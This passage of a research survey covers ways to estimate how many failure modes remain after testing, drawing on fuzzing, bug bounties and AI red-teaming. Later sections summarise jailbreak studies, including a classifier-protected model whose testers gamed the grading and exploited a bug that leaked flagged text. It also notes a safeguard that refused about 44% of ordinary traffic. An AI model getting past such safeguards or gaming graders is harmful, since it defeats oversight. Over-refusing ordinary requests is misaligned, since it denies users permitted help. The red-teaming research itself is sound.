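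This only works if testers log duplicates. If A's testers had kept only one report of each mode, all ten modes would look like singletons, and the estimate would be 10/500, or 2%, about thirty times too high. Bug bounties that reward only the first report of a flaw encourage testers to leave out repeats. The estimate also depends on how testers group failures. If they filed each of A's 50 failures as a separate mode because the wording differed, they would conclude that A was like B. Filing every failure under "wrong answer" would leave no singletons in either model.

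#### How precise is the estimate?

Chang and colleagues compared several confidence intervals for the missing mass in simulations. The simplest 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n*, where *f*₂ is the number of modes seen exactly twice. For model B, with 50 singletons and no mode seen twice, the interval runs from about 7% to 13%. For a search of model A with no singletons and no modes seen twice, both limits are zero, so the interval is far too narrow. An interval based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, avoids this problem. With no singletons, its upper limit is about 3.7/*n*, or 0.74% after 500 attempts. Chang and colleagues got good results by using the Poisson interval when √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂) was below 2 and the simple interval otherwise.

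These intervals are approximations. There is also a guarantee that holds for any set of probabilities, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) takes from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz. With 95% probability, the estimate is within

1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / *n*)

of the true missing mass. That comes to 23 percentage points after 500 attempts and half a point after a million. Such a margin is useless to a team that wants to know whether the remaining risk is one in ten thousand or one in a hundred thousand. That team needs the error to be small *relative* to the missing mass, which itself shrinks as the search goes on.

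*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator can guarantee this for every set of probabilities. The proof uses pairs of distributions that differ only in how they divide a little probability between two rare outcomes. One distribution gives a quarter of it to the first outcome and three quarters to the second, and the other does the reverse. Suppose that a search finds the first outcome but not the second, and nothing rarer. The same log could then come from either distribution, even though the missing mass is 40% larger in one than in the other. An estimator gives only one answer for that log, so it must be wrong for at least one of the distributions. The probability of such a case stays above a fixed minimum however long the search runs, so more testing does not remove the problem.

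That minimum is only 1 in 5,000 in the proof, though Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the best value. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee but does not show that estimates are usually bad. The Good–Turing estimate does become accurate in relative terms when there is a long tail of ever rarer modes, as in a power law, because some modes will then always be singletons. It can fail when frequency drops very quickly from one mode to the next. A team that relies on a very small estimate is therefore assuming something about how the rare failures it has not seen are distributed.

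### Experience from software testing

*Fuzzing* tests a program by running it on millions of randomly altered inputs. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the ecologists' methods to fuzzing, treating each distinct route through the code as a "species". He ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, for a week on a library that reads JPEG images.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
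| Routes seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new route | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Time since the last new route | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The singletons showed that discovery had slowed almost tenfold. The time since the last discovery suggested that it was speeding up, because the latest find was only seconds old. Böhme found that this time could swing by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds, so it is a poor guide to the current rate.

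The fuzzer never made the library crash. Any crash would have followed a new route through the code, so the estimated chance of finding a new route is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. Testers can therefore learn from a search that finds no failures if they can count something more common. A red team might count a language model's distinct behaviours in this way, but it would need a rule for telling them apart, and few such rules are as clear as a record of which code ran.

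Böhme also estimated the total number of routes with a formula called Chao1, which adds about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number already found. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 routes, and the estimated total was about 6,370. After a day the estimate was about 5,200, which was too low, because the fuzzer had found 5,392 routes by the end of the week. Discovery had almost stopped by then, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too high.

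Part of the difficulty is that AFL keeps inputs that reached new code and alters them further, which raises the chance of reaching nearby code as the search goes on. The estimates assume that these chances stay fixed. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for fuzzers of this type. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks acceptable might need to search orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. Human red-teamers also usually try variations on a trick that works, so estimates based on their testing may be too low for the same reason.

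Estimates can also come out too high when one attempt reveals many things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program with a long stretch of code that the fuzzer first reaches on its 100th run. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of 10.21. They instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this method reduced the typical error to a fifth of its previous size. Testers of AI agents could have the same problem, because one long session may expose several new failure modes, and the same remedy would apply.

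### Two teams and their overlap

The Good–Turing estimate concerns the next attempt. To estimate how many failure modes exist, testers can compare the lists of two teams that searched independently. Suppose that one team finds 20 modes, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's modes. If it found half of all the others too, its 15 finds are half of the total, so there are about

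20 × 15 / 10 = 30

modes. The teams have found 25 between them, which leaves about five. Ecologists call this *capture–recapture*, because they use it on animals that they catch, mark, release and catch again. A common correction for small numbers, the Chapman formula, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, and gives 29.5.

The weak point is the assumption that the second team, having found half of the first team's modes, also found half of all the others. Suppose there are 30 modes of the kinds both teams know how to look for, plus 300 that appear only in languages no tester speaks. The teams would still expect to find 20 and 15 modes, with 10 in common, and would still estimate a total of 30. Teams that think alike find the same things, and their large overlap makes the list look more complete than it is. Dividing up the work makes the list look less complete than it is. If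 one team tests medical advice and the other tests computer code, they may share only two finds, which raises the estimate to 150.

Errors in the lists also distort the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) works out a simple case in which one list is complete and correct, but only two thirds of the items on the other are real. The estimated total is then one and a half times the true total. Teams should therefore confirm that their failures are real before they compare lists, and agree on which ones count as the same.

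Software engineers have used capture–recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people inspect a document. The estimates tend to be too low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam attribute this to assumptions that software development does not fully meet, and propose a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. This suggests that comparing just two red teams would not give a reliable estimate. Some AI developers could add automated testers as further "inspectors", provided that these don't all use the same attacks.

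### Curves that level off and curves that do not

Software engineers also fit a formula to the running total of faults and extend it into the future. Most of these *reliability growth models* assume that the total levels off. In the classic Goel–Okumoto model, each further hour of testing finds a fixed share of the faults that remain. Other formulas fit the same early data, but their totals never level off.

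Suppose that a team finds 20 failure modes in its first 100 hours and 10 more in the next 100. Three curves pass exactly through both points:

| Hours of testing | Levels off | Logarithm | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 400 | 37.5 | 40 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 53 | 77 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 86 | 296 |

The first curve implies that there are 40 modes and the team has already found three quarters of them, while the third implies that the team has hardly started. Another 200 hours of testing would not show which curve is right, because the curves predict 7.5, 10 and 15 more finds, and chance could easily move a count of 10 up or down by three or more.

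Which curve is right depends on how common the failure modes are. If all are equally common, as in model A, the total levels off. If rarer modes are more numerous, the total keeps rising. The curve is logarithmic when there are about as many modes at each level of rarity. For example, if ten modes come up once in 100 attempts, ten once in 1,000, ten once in 10,000, and so on, each tenfold increase in effort uncovers roughly ten more.

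Böhme and Falk found roughly this pattern in fuzzing. In tests on almost 300 programs, finding the same bugs in half the time took twice as many machines, but each *additional* bug found within a fixed time multiplied the number of machines needed. They estimated this by rescaling the timings of real runs, not by running thousands of machines. They also ignored the overhead of coordinating machines, so the true number needed would be higher.

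*The Architecture of Errors* proposes a similar rule for language models. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, assume that within a fixed use, such as reviewing one type of contract, the number of failure modes found after *T* failures is at most

*A* + *σ* ln *T*,

up to a ceiling set by the task. *A* and *σ* (sigma) are constants, and they take *σ* to be about 1.85. If discovery keeps pace with this limit, finding five more modes takes e^(5/1.85), or about 15, times as many failures. Ten more take about 220 times as many. The formula counts failures and not attempts, so if the model also fails half as often, the number of attempts needed doubles again.

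On this view, we should expect a very low discovery rate late in any long search, whether or not the model has improved. But the evidence for the numbers is weak. Arbuzov and colleagues derived *σ* from published lists that sort between 10,000 and 300,000 errors into 8 to 20 categories. Researchers chose those categories, and a list of 17 may be short because readers prefer short lists. As Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge, no one had tracked how the number of modes grew within a single use as failures accumulated. They also note that a power law usually results when a few types of event are very common and many are rare, as with words in a text. If the number of modes grew with the square root of the number of failures, going from 17 modes to 22 would take about 1.7 times as much data, not 15 times.

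Any extrapolation also assumes that testers will keep searching in the same way. Ten minutes into one of Böhme's fuzzing runs, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the program's statements, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had reached a new part of the program. A new jailbreak technique could similarly cause a sudden rise in a discovery curve that had been flat for months.

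### Searches that find nothing

Sometimes a search finds no failures. If the failure rate is *r* and attempts are independent, the chance of *n* clean attempts in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. After 500 clean attempts the limit is 0.6%, which still allows up to 6,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need three million clean attempts.

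It matters a great deal here whether the attempts are independent, because five hundred rewordings of one question may all succeed for the same reason and may together provide little more evidence than a single attempt. Chang and colleagues' limit of 3.7/*n* for searches without singletons comes from nearly the same calculation, with a 2.5% chance in place of 5%. But their limit applies only to the chance of a *new* failure mode, while the rule of three applies to the chance of any failure, because the testers have seen none.

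#### Time to the first failure

Many red-team searches stop as soon as they succeed, or when time runs out. A *censored search* is one that ends without success, which gives only a lower limit on the time needed. Leaving out censored searches can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose ten searches of an old model all succeed, after five hours on average. On a new model, four succeed after three hours on average, and six reach the ten-hour limit without success. The new model's ten searches would have taken at least 7.2 hours on average if the testers had continued until they succeeded, but counting only the four successes makes it look easier to break than the old model.

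*Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, accounts for censored cases. Suppose ten testers start work and one succeeds at hour 2, so nine in ten searches have "survived". Three testers leave at hour 4 for other work, and one of the remaining six succeeds at hour 6. The estimated chance of getting past hour 6 without a success is 9/10 × 5/6, or 75%, so the chance of a success by then is 25%. Dividing two successes by ten testers would give 20%, but that treats the three who left as if they had kept trying until hour 6 and failed. This calculation, the Kaplan–Meier method, assumes that the testers who left had the same prospects as those who stayed, so 25% is too high if they left because they were stuck.

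*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied these tools to AI agents. Its automated attacker tried up to ten strategies to get an agent to carry out each harmful task. The paper defines a discovery function, Dis(*s*), as the probability that one of the first *s* strategies succeeds, and summarizes the curve by adding its values from the first strategy to the last. Suppose that two agents each comply on 60% of tasks within ten strategies. An agent that always complies on the first strategy for those tasks scores 6, while one that complies only on the tenth scores 0.6, even though the ordinary success rate is the same for both.

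They also compare *hazards*. A strategy's hazard is the chance that it succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed. To measure the effect of the attacker's language, they compare hazards within the same harmful task, so that a language does not look more dangerous just because it was used on easier tasks.

The hazard can fall within a search even if the model is not becoming more resistant. Suppose that each strategy has a 50% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 1% chance on the rest. The first strategy succeeds on about 25% of tasks. By the sixth, nearly all of the easy tasks have dropped out and the hazard is under 3%, though the model is the same. The curve for first successes flattens for the same reason as the curve for new failure modes, but it counts tasks rather than modes. A search that stops at its first success cannot produce repeats, so it provides no singletons from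 which to estimate what remains to be found. Counts of the hours needed to get past a model's safeguards have the same limitation.

### When use differs from the search

Each of these methods estimates what would happen if the same kind of search continued. Applying the estimates to users or attackers requires assuming that their future use will resemble the search. Böhme states that his estimates hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the remaining risk as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient tool finds something the tester missed, so the estimate does not cover a better-equipped attacker.

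The resemblance need not be exact. Suppose no undiscovered failure mode is more than *k* times as common in ordinary use as in the search. Then the chance that a use triggers an undiscovered mode is at most *k* times the search's missing mass. If the missing mass is 0.07% and *k* is 20, users meet undiscovered failures in at most 1.4% of uses. But testers cannot measure *k* for modes they haven't found. If users can trigger a mode that the search never could, no value of *k* is large enough. The 300 failure modes in languages that no tester speaks are an example, and further testing by the same people would not reveal them.

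Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, instead apply the Good–Turing estimate to reports from users who try out software before its release. Each report records one encounter with a defect, so a defect that many users meet appears many times. They argue that the share of reports about defects reported only once is an upper bound on the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect. The method needs no separate study of how people use the software, because the reports already reflect that.

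The bound holds on average but not in every sample. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true value in 47% of samples. A developer who wants a safe limit for one particular release should therefore add a margin for chance. The simulation counted only encounters with defects, so its percentages are per encounter, not per use. If 5% of encounters involve defects seen once, but only one use in ten runs into any defect, the estimated chance of meeting an undiscovered defect is 0.5% per use.

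Repairs also complicate the estimate, because one fault can hide others. If an AI agent often fails to log in to a website, users rarely see what it would do wrong afterwards. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that hidden faults cannot affect users as long as the first fault keeps users from reaching them, so the estimate remains valid for the software as it stands. Once a developer fixes the login, the agent can reach new situations that the old reports don't cover, and the developer has to collect new reports.

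The reports must also record every encounter with a bug. Public bug lists do not, because people usually file a bug once however many users it affects, so Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend automatic crash reports instead. Software can easily detect a crash, but a chatbot's false statement triggers no automatic report, and the user may believe it and so not report it either. To apply the method to a language model, a developer would have to check a random sample of ordinary conversations for failures, including conversations that no user complained about.

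## What do bug bounties and software testing show about falling discovery rates?

People have been looking for faults in ordinary software for far longer than in AI models. Part of the record comes from bug bounties, which usually pay only for the first report of each flaw, so their payment records list new flaws by date and leave out repeats. The records don't include how long people searched, so they can be used to calculate finds per week but not finds per hour of work.

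Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. Their data run to February 2016. In most programmes, finds peaked within weeks of the launch. After that burst, the typical weekly number fell roughly in proportion to

1/*t*^0.4,

where *t* is the time since the launch.

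This decline is slow. A programme that finds ten flaws in week 10 would still find about four in week 100, because a tenfold increase in time cuts the weekly rate to about 40% (10^−0.4 ≈ 0.40). The running total grows in proportion to *t*^0.6, so a search that lasts ten times as long finds about four times as many flaws, and the total never levels off. Leaving aside the launch burst, about three quarters of the flaws found in the first 100 weeks would turn up after week 10. The curve is almost the same as the power law, one of the three growth curves compared earlier.

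HackerOne opened in December 2013, so the data cover little more than two years. They cannot show whether real programmes would follow the curve for ten years.

### Fewer bugs or fewer hunters?

Maillart and colleagues start their explanation of the decline with a single bounty hunter. In their model, the hunter's chance of reaching each further flaw is the chance of reaching the previous one multiplied by a constant *β* (beta), which is less than one. If *β* is 0.7, a hunter who has found one flaw has a 70% chance of reaching a second, a 49% chance of reaching a third and about a 3% chance of reaching an eleventh. They reason that each person has particular skills and habits, and soon uses up the flaws that these can reveal.

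The measured decline for individuals was steep, but it did not quite follow a constant factor. The frequency of a hunter's *k*th find in one programme fell roughly as 1/*k*^1.85, which leaves more people with long runs of finds than a constant factor would. This could happen if some hunters stop finding bugs sooner than others.

If each hunter eventually stops finding bugs but new hunters bring different skills, a programme should gain from recruiting more people. The number of bugs found grew slightly faster than the number of hunters, in proportion to its 1.10th power, so a programme with twice as many hunters found about 2.14 times as many bugs. If the hunters had been competing for a few remaining bugs, twice as many people would have found less than twice as many, because more of them would have reported the same ones. The faster growth suggests the programmes were far from running out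 of bugs. But programmes with plenty of easy bugs may also have attracted more hunters, which would produce the same relationship.

Hunters also have a financial reason to leave one programme for another. Within one programme, a hunter's total reward by the *k*th find grows as *k*^1.40, but the chance of getting that far falls faster. The product of the two falls as 1/*k*^0.45, so by the tenth find it is down to about 35% of its starting value. Across all programmes together, this product rises slowly.

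The monthly reports show people moving to new programmes. For each new programme that opened in a month, existing programmes each received about 1.2 fewer reports, after allowing for their age, their website's popularity and their average reward. Older programmes lost fewer reports than younger ones, although Maillart and colleagues had expected them to lose the most.

The falling curve therefore reflects both a shrinking stock of findable bugs and a shrinking number of people looking for them. Suppose a programme's weekly finds drop from ten to four. If the number of active hunters has dropped from 50 to 20, each still finds a bug every five weeks on average, and there is no sign that bugs are getting scarcer. If all 50 are still searching as hard as before, each now takes 12.5 weeks on average to find one, so bugs have become harder to find. The payment records would be identical in both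 cases. Maillart and colleagues had no data on the hours hunters spent searching and name this as a limitation.

Two programmes did not follow the usual curve. Hunters found bugs at an almost constant rate in Twitter's programme, while discoveries in the programme of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after the launch. Maillart and colleagues suggest that promotion, media attention or changes to the programmes might explain this, but they had no specific information. A burst of publicity or a large batch of new code could produce a late peak, but running out of bugs would not. Twitter's steady rate might mean that its engineers added flaws about as fast as hunters found them, or that new hunters kept replacing those who left.

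Other software records have the same ambiguity. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) studied security repairs in the Mozilla, Apache and Tomcat projects. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people making repairs changed in proportion to the number of repairs. The need for more repairs in a given year might have drawn in more people, or the repairs might have increased because more people were working on them.

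### Does finding bugs use them up?

Researchers were arguing about whether searching depletes the stock of flaws well before HackerOne existed. In a 2004 workshop paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla questioned whether publishing security flaws did any good. Publishing a flaw prevents harm if attackers would otherwise have found it. If the stock of flaws is so large that searching barely reduces it, attackers would probably never have found that particular flaw, and publishing it mainly tells them about it.

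Rescorla took records from ICAT, a vulnerability database run by a US government agency, and used the oldest version listed as affected to estimate when each flaw had entered the software. He then used two methods to look for a decline in the discovery rate.

He first followed four products from their release: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Each had between 39 and 111 known flaws. Straight lines fitted to the quarterly counts sloped downwards for three of the four, but chance could explain every slope. A further test for trends found a significant decline only at the very end of each series, where the data were least reliable.

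He also grouped flaws by the year they entered any of the products he studied, from 1997 to 2000. Only the flaws from 1999 showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. When he pooled all 1,391 flaws, the number found fell with age, with a half-life of about two and a half years. But pooling exaggerates the decline, because a product released near the end of the period cannot yet have any old flaws. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

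That is weaker than showing that the rate was constant, because with 39 flaws spread over about three years, random variation could easily obscure a real decline.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), answered with better data on a single operating system, OpenBSD. Its developers had long put security first, and its entire code history is public. The researchers merged five lists of flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, then read old versions of the code to find out when each flaw had entered it. They counted a flaw as found when someone reported or repaired it, whichever came first.

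Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in the version released in May 1998. Ozment and Schechter based their test on these *foundational* flaws. Nobody could add to that group later, so it is like the set of failure modes in an unchanged AI model. Reports of foundational flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would plausibly explain. Ozment and Schechter tried seven growth models, and only one fitted acceptably. Under that model, the rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and people had found an estimated 67.6% of the foundational flaws, leaving about 42.

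The decline was slow. Half of the foundational flaws that people found had gone undiscovered for at least 2.6 years after the study began. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, an earlier paper by one of the two researchers, Ozment, had shown a faster decline that started earlier. According to a note added to that paper, readers should use the newer analysis instead.

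The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rescorla could not rule out a slow decline in the discovery rate, and Ozment and Schechter found one in a system whose developers worked unusually hard on security. They also dated flaws more reliably. Rescorla used ICAT, which often omitted old affected versions, so flaws could look younger than they were.

Neither study measured how hard people were searching for flaws. Rescorla's only indicator of effort was the number of flaws they found, which was also the quantity he wanted to explain. Ozment and Schechter note that vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched, for how long or how skilfully. If researchers had lost interest in OpenBSD's older code after 2001, reports would have fallen in much the same way.

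In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 2020, with 263 flaws over 22 years, and also studied 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser. They concluded that OpenBSD and Firefox had both become more secure, though newly written code had not consistently improved. They warn that the latest versions may contain more flaws than their figures show. Any record of this kind has the same problem, because it includes only flaws that someone has found, and people have had the least time to search the newest code.

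### What AI found in the same code

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes flaws that an Anthropic model found in widely used software. One flaw in OpenBSD allowed an attacker to crash a machine over the network. It was in code added in 1998, so it was present for nearly the whole period of both OpenBSD studies, but neither counted it.

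The flaw combined two mistakes in the way OpenBSD tracked missing network data. When another machine acknowledged receiving a range of data, OpenBSD checked whether the end of the range was plausible but didn't check the start. That was normally harmless. A second piece of code could crash the system, but only if the start of the range was both below one limit and above another, which looks impossible. An attacker could choose a start so far from the plausible values that the arithmetic overflowed, making both comparisons true. A reviewer who looked at either mistake alone would have had good reason to dismiss it.

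The researchers ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The successful run cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The runs also produced several dozen other findings.

They also reported a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that processes video. Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg heavily, but both the fuzzers and human reviewers had missed the flaw. Triggering it takes a video frame with 65,536 slices, while ordinary frames have a handful.

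These finds are consistent with the decline that Ozment and Schechter measured, since people may well have been using up the flaws they knew how to find. Carlini and colleagues similarly write that almost all trivial bugs in such frequently audited code are gone. But the finds undermine the stronger conclusion that a low discovery rate meant few serious flaws remained. The estimate of 42 remaining foundational flaws described what people would eventually find if they kept searching in the same way, and search methods have since changed.

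The several dozen new findings cannot be compared with the 263 in the older record, because they may include minor bugs that Shi and colleagues would not have counted. Anthropic's own tests on roughly a thousand open-source projects allow a cleaner comparison. The researchers ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in the code and graded the worst crash it caused. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, which neither of the others did. The tests and the number of runs were the same for each model, so the increase came from better searching, not worse software.

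### Searchers that run dry

Some methods stop finding new flaws much sooner than others. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, compared them with the formula

*R* = *C* / *t*^*α*.

Here *R* is the number of new flaws found per week, *C* is the initial rate and *t* is the number of weeks. A large *α* (alpha) means the searcher quickly runs out of flaws to find. The running total approaches a limit if *α* is above 1 and grows without limit if *α* is below 1.

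Lohn and Jackson used earlier experiments to set *α* between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers that ignore a program's inner workings. For bounty hunters as a group, they used the value of 0.4 that Maillart and colleagues had measured. They added two imaginary AI searchers, one ten times as fast as people and one more inventive, with an *α* one-tenth as large. The table applies their formula and starting rates, with *α* = 3 for the fuzzer.

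| Week | Fuzzer | Bounty hunters | More inventive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| 52 | 0.0006 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| 520 | almost 0 | 0.5 | 4.7 |

The fuzzer initially finds flaws about 14 times as fast as the hunters, but by week 4 it is slower. From week 1 onwards it would find only about 43 flaws however long it ran, and the hunters would pass that total after about 16 weeks. In Lohn and Jackson's projection, the fuzzer's rate reaches zero within a few months, while the hunters and both imaginary AI systems are still finding flaws after ten years.

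An engineer who watched only the fuzzer would therefore see discovery stop in software that still had many flaws. For example, Lohn and Jackson estimated the fuzzer's starting rate from an 18-day test of FFmpeg, and Mythos Preview later found the 16-year-old flaw in the same software.

The projection is only a rough guide because the estimates for fuzzers and people come from different software, and nobody ran the two together for ten years. Fuzzers may also keep finding more than the table suggests. In Böhme and Falk's fuzzing experiments, described earlier, discoveries grew roughly with the logarithm of effort, which corresponds to an *α* of about 1.

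Lohn and Jackson interpret a small *α* as a sign of creativity, but the bounty figure describes a crowd whose members kept changing. Maillart and colleagues showed that individual hunters quickly ran out of bugs they could find. Newcomers with other skills kept the total growing. A fixed team of red-teamers might behave more like the fuzzer than the crowd, and its discovery rate could fall steeply because the team had run out of ideas.

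### When AI writes the reports

AI tools also changed what people sent to bug bounties. For example, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, launched a bounty with HackerOne in April 2019. During 2025, low-quality reports written with AI became so frequent that the developers ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, as they announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

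Curl's maintainers had tried milder measures. According to LWN, a news site about free software, the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning reporters failed because anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree.

Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that the number of reports had gone down since the bounty closed, but he thought it too early to be sure, because curl had moved its reporting to another platform at the same time. In March the developers moved reporting back to HackerOne, and the number rose well above its old level. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote that by late May they were receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that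 of 2024.

This time the reports were mostly good. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg says that nearly all of them showed signs of AI help, and that the share developers confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15% to 16%. At that rate, one report a day would mean 55 or more confirmed vulnerabilities a year, close to Stenberg's projection of a record 50 or so for 2026. Stenberg reported in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* that the number of vulnerabilities waiting for publication had risen from thirteen to eighteen in a week.

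The discovery rate for curl rose between 2024 and 2026 because many more people could search the code well. The code itself probably did not become several times worse. The lower rate in 2024 reflected a shortage of capable searchers, so it was not a reliable measure of curl's security.

The number of discoveries also depends on what counts as one. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 findings that an AI scanner produced in curl. The developers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. The scanner therefore made 41 discoveries if ordinary bugs count, but five if only vulnerabilities do. Only about 43% of ordinary security reports earlier in 2026 had turned out to be bugs but not vulnerabilities, so counting every bug would make the scanner look far better against human reporters than counting only vulnerabilities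 would.

Google also had trouble with the volume of reports, and in October 2026 it temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that automated submissions had risen sharply and that, according to Google, many were invalid. Google had warned in March about reports of nonexistent bugs and of real bugs with little impact. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, adds that the invalid reports had overwhelmed the reviewers.

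When a bug bounty receives many invalid reports, the number of flaws it confirms can fall even as hunters find more. Suppose that reviewers can check 20 reports a week. At first they receive 20, three of them valid, and confirm all three. Later they receive 100, five of them valid. If they check 20 at random, they will confirm one on average. While a programme is paused, it records no new flaws, however many people find.

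## Does a longer search for a jailbreak show that safeguards have improved?

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tested whether larger language models are harder to provoke into harmful answers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to chat with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. The assistant ran on models of three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). Each size came in four types:

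- The plain model received one example conversation to show it how an assistant talks.
- The prompted model received 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.
- The model with rejection sampling wrote 16 answers each time, and the tester saw the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful.
- The RLHF model had learned, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, to write answers that the scoring model rated highly.

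The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, but size made little difference for the other three types. The models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size, but they tended to stay harmless by being evasive. The prompted models were not significantly harder to attack than the plain ones, although prompting had appeared to work well in the group's earlier tests with fixed questions.

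The workers did not know which model they were attacking, and the researchers assigned them at random, so differences between workers probably don't explain the result. However, about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the result depends heavily on what they tried. The researchers also measured how well each attack succeeded, not how long people took to find a new attack that worked, so the result is closer to a fooling rate than to a discovery rate. Later tests of safeguards did record how much effort people put into searching.

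### No universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours

A *universal jailbreak* is one strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. Developers worry about universal jailbreaks more than about single harmful answers, because a dangerous project has many steps. An attacker with an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step would have only about a 0.6% chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step project. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker would get nearly all of the answers.

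*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had protected with two *classifiers*, extra models that judge whether text is harmful. One checked the user's messages, and the other checked the main model's answers as it wrote them. The researchers invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, to try to make the protected model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. The bounty paid up to $15,000 per report.

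Nobody got all ten answers with one strategy. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

That interval is wide because nobody timed the testers. The researchers divided the usage logs into equal blocks of time and counted a tester as active in any block that contained a query. With five-minute blocks, someone who sends queries at 10:01, 10:03 and 10:12 is active in two blocks, which count as ten minutes. Longer blocks count more thinking time as work, so the researchers chose the length that best matched the hours 69 testers had reported in a survey. They then checked the method on testers whose answers they had held back. They needed a nominal 99.9% interval to cover the true total in 90% of these checks. Sharma and colleagues add that the survey answers may overstate the hours worked.

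By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours of searching is still consistent with a rate as high as one every 1,570 hours or so. If the testers worked only 3,242 hours, the upper limit is about one every 1,080 hours.

The count of zero also depends on the definition of success. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. A developer who counted those would have recorded a serious flaw about every 520 hours of the bounty. But when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five. They concluded that most of the successful testers had exploited the grading system instead of getting past the classifiers. Another report seemed to answer every question, but the researchers traced it to a bug that let some text through after a classifier had flagged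 the answer. They did not count it, although an attacker could exploit a bug like that just as well as a flaw in the classifier.

The system also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A safeguard that blocked every request would withstand a search of any length, so the length of a search means little without the refusal rate.

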